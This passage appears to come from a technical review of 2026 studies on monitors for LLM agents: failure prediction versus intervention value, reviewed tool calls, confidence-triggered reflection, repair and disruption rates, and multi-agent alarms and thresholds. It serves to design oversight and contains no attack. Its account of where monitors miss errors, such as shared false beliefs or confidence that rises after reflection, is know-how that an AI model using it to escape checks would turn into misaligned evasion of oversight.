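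Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured the difference between risk (how likely a run is to fail) and advantage (how much an intervention would help). They replayed ALFWorld runs by small Qwen and Llama agents up to a chosen point, then tried continuing, handing over to an expert and quitting. Their score for predicting failure had an AUROC of 0.74 and was well calibrated. But a score above 0.7 did not show whether to hand over or quit, since handing over was best in 46% of these cases and quitting in 48%.

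They then trained two monitors with the same inputs and the same kind of model, one to predict failure and the other to predict the value of handing over. Regret, the average value lost compared with the best action in hindsight, was 0.513 for the first monitor and 0.094 for the second. Recalibrating a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not change its regret.

The expert in those comparisons was close to ideal, which favors handing over. A more realistic test on 300 new tasks replaced the expert with GPT-5.4. A monitor trained on the results of interventions handed over 35% of runs, and 45% of all runs succeeded. A monitor that acted on predicted failure handed over 48%, and 37% of all runs succeeded. The first monitor also used more detailed information about each run, so its training target may not explain the whole difference. Gains were small on GSM8K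 and HotpotQA, where the intervention was only to have the same model check its answer and try again.

Because a developer can't replay a conversation with a real customer, *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) proposes a randomized experiment. Each tool call an agent proposes is randomly assigned either to run at once or to go to a reviewer first. Comparing the final outcomes gives the average effect of a review for each type of call. In a simulated shop, the researchers estimated that reviews raised success for several kinds of order-handling calls. On ToolSandbox, a benchmark of tool use, the effect varied with the agent and the skill the task required.

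You can't add the effects of separate reviews together, because one review changes what later ones find. If two reviews would catch the same mistake, and either alone would raise the success rate by 10 points, doing both would still raise it by only 10.

### Experiments that act on uncertainty

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) addresses the "Spiral of Hallucination", in which an early mistake enters an agent's record and misleads later steps. The paper's agent states its confidence in each action and the reason for any doubt, and keeps both in its memory. If its confidence is below a threshold, it reflects before acting by generating three alternatives that take the stated doubt into account. It revises them if they still seem uncertain, then chooses the action with the highest combined confidence.

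This raised the success rate from 63.6% to 74.3% on 140 ALFWorld tasks, and from 29.3% to 42.9% on 140 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Keeping the doubts in memory without reflecting raised the rates only to 65.7% and 31.4%. A simpler method that sampled six actions at every step and took the most common one reached 69.5% and 37.1%, so extra sampling may account for more than half of the gain.

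The method repaired 14.3% of all ALFWorld tasks and broke 3.6%. In one broken run, the agent had correctly found a pen on a desk, but low confidence triggered reflection, which raised the possibility that the pen was a pencil. The agent then searched a drawer and ran out of steps.

A separate comparison on ALFWorld shows how the costs depend on the threshold. These figures are for agents that could read their full history.

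| Confidence threshold | Steps that triggered reflection | Tasks completed | Model calls | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 35.2% | 87.1% | 1,013 | 2,880 |
| 0.85 | 35.5% | 87.9% | 1,000 | 2,814 |
| 0.90 | 77.3% | 92.1% | 2,097 | 2,717 |
| 0.95 | 82.8% | 90.0% | 2,201 | 2,661 |

The call count seems to include only reflection calls, since it is lower than the number of steps. Raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 doubled the calls, and the workflow completed about six more of the 140 tasks. At 0.90, more than three quarters of steps triggered reflection, so the confidence score did little to select which steps to examine.

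Reflection usually raised the agent's confidence, often by more in failed runs than in successful ones. In some failed runs, the agent had invented a plausible but wrong solution and then become confident in it. A monitor should therefore require new evidence before clearing an alarm, even if the agent is more confident after reflection.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intervention Paradox* that intervention often did harm. They trained a small model, the critic, to predict failure. When the critic raised an alarm, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or added a warning to the agent's record. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, for the best of four versions of this intervention.

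| Agent's model | HotpotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −2.3 | −4.4 | +2.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.0 | −3.3 | +1.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | −25.5 | −30.0 | +0.5 |

The critic's AUROC was 0.94 on HotpotQA and GAIA tasks it had not seen in training, so poor prediction doesn't seem to explain the losses. But that figure comes from only 21 tasks and may partly measure how hard each task was.

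Vasudev and colleagues explain the results with three rates. Let $p$ be the share of runs that fail without intervention, $r$ the share of those failures that intervention repairs, and $d$ the share of successful runs that it breaks. The success rate changes by

$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d,$$

so intervention helps only if $p > d/(r+d)$. In a pilot with Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, $r$ was about 12% and $d$ about 56%, which means that intervention pays only if more than 82% of runs would otherwise fail. About 89% did, and the formula predicts a gain of 4.7 points.

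Applying the same formula to Zhang, Choubey and colleagues' ALFWorld results gives a repair rate of 39% and a disruption rate of 6%, so their method would help when more than about 13% of runs fail. Vasudev and colleagues used the same benchmark, so the difference between the two results must come from the agents and the interventions. One possible reason is that Vasudev and colleagues' agents received only a warning that failure was likely, while Zhang, Choubey and colleagues' agents had a stated reason for the doubt and several alternatives to compare.

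### Tests with several agents

Zhang, Choubey and colleagues also applied their method to a hand-off in a research system where a planner divides a topic among several researcher agents. The planner states its confidence in the plan, and the researchers receive the plan only after that confidence passes the threshold or the planner has finished reflecting. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the final reports scored 51.97 out of 100 for quality, compared with 50.62 for the original system. The same model judged the reports. Because the planner comes first, its confidence reflects only local uncertainty, so the test doesn't show whether propagated scores help.

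*Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (Li, Yan and Wu, 2026) studied a workflow with an orchestrator, a search agent and an execution agent. Its warnings were based on signs such as loops, failing tools and searches that found little new, rather than on uncertainty scores. In failed runs with a warning, 58.1% of the tokens came after the first warning, so an early response could have saved much of the computation. In a pilot with ten tasks, the system responded to warnings by varying its searches or demanding evidence, and the share of tokens used after a warning fell from 63.8% to 30.4%. This drop shows a saving in computation but doesn't show whether the answers improved.

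Neither experiment acted on uncertainty passed from one agent to another. A direct test would run the same workflow with two monitors, one using local scores to raise alarms and the other using propagated scores, allow each the same number of checks, and compare the final answers. The multi-agent results also come from benchmarks and pilots, which don't measure the staff time spent on false alarms or the harm errors do to customers.

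### Errors that raise no alarm

If all the agents share a false belief, every local uncertainty can be low. Four agents in a chain, each with a local uncertainty of 0.02, have a final propagated uncertainty of at most 0.08, even if they all repeat the same mistake.

The remedy is an outside check, such as opening the annual report or running a program against its tests. A monitor should send some outputs for such a check even if their uncertainty scores are low. In the illustration with an AUROC of 0.75, checking 50 randomly chosen unflagged runs would uncover about seven failures. Random checks also make it possible to estimate how many errors the monitor misses, which can't be done from alarms alone.

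### Thresholds that drift during a run

A fixed threshold works badly when scores rise with the length of a run. In a chain where every agent has a local uncertainty of 0.05 and accepts everything it receives, the propagated uncertainty passes 0.30 at the seventh agent, so an alarm set at 0.30 would interrupt every such run. Stated confidence can instead understate uncertainty late in a run, as it did when agents became overconfident in Lin and colleagues' long runs.

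A developer can correct for both problems by calibrating each stage separately, using past runs that reached that stage. In a workflow with fixed roles, this means a separate threshold for each hand-off.

Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. If each of five hand-offs has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, 41% of good runs will have at least one. Keeping the rate for the whole run at 10% would require a rate of about 2% at each hand-off. Statisticians handle this problem with an e-process, a running score whose expected value stays at or below 1 as long as nothing is wrong. In that case, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often it is checked. Lin and colleagues regard building an e-process for agents as an open problem, because it requires a model of how scores behave when the run is going well.

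### Alarms that cost more than the errors

Suppose a check costs €2 and repairs half of the failures that the monitor catches. In the illustration, 154 alarms cost €308 and repair 37 runs, so the monitor saves money only if a failure costs more than about €8. If only 2% of runs fail, that threshold rises to about €57. Both thresholds exclude the cost of good runs that the intervention breaks.

The threshold should therefore depend on the stakes at each hand-off. A low threshold makes sense before the workflow sends an email or a payment, and a higher one before a search that is easy to repeat. *Learn then Bet* (2026) learns rules from past runs, such as raising an alarm when an agent repeats an action and the tool call fails, and tries directly to limit how often these rules stop runs that need no help.

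Before enabling any automatic response, a developer can estimate the repair and disruption rates in a pilot. Vasudev and colleagues recommend 50 tasks, each run with and without the intervention. But if 89% of runs fail, one pass through 50 tasks contains only five or six successes, too few to estimate precisely how often the intervention breaks a good run.
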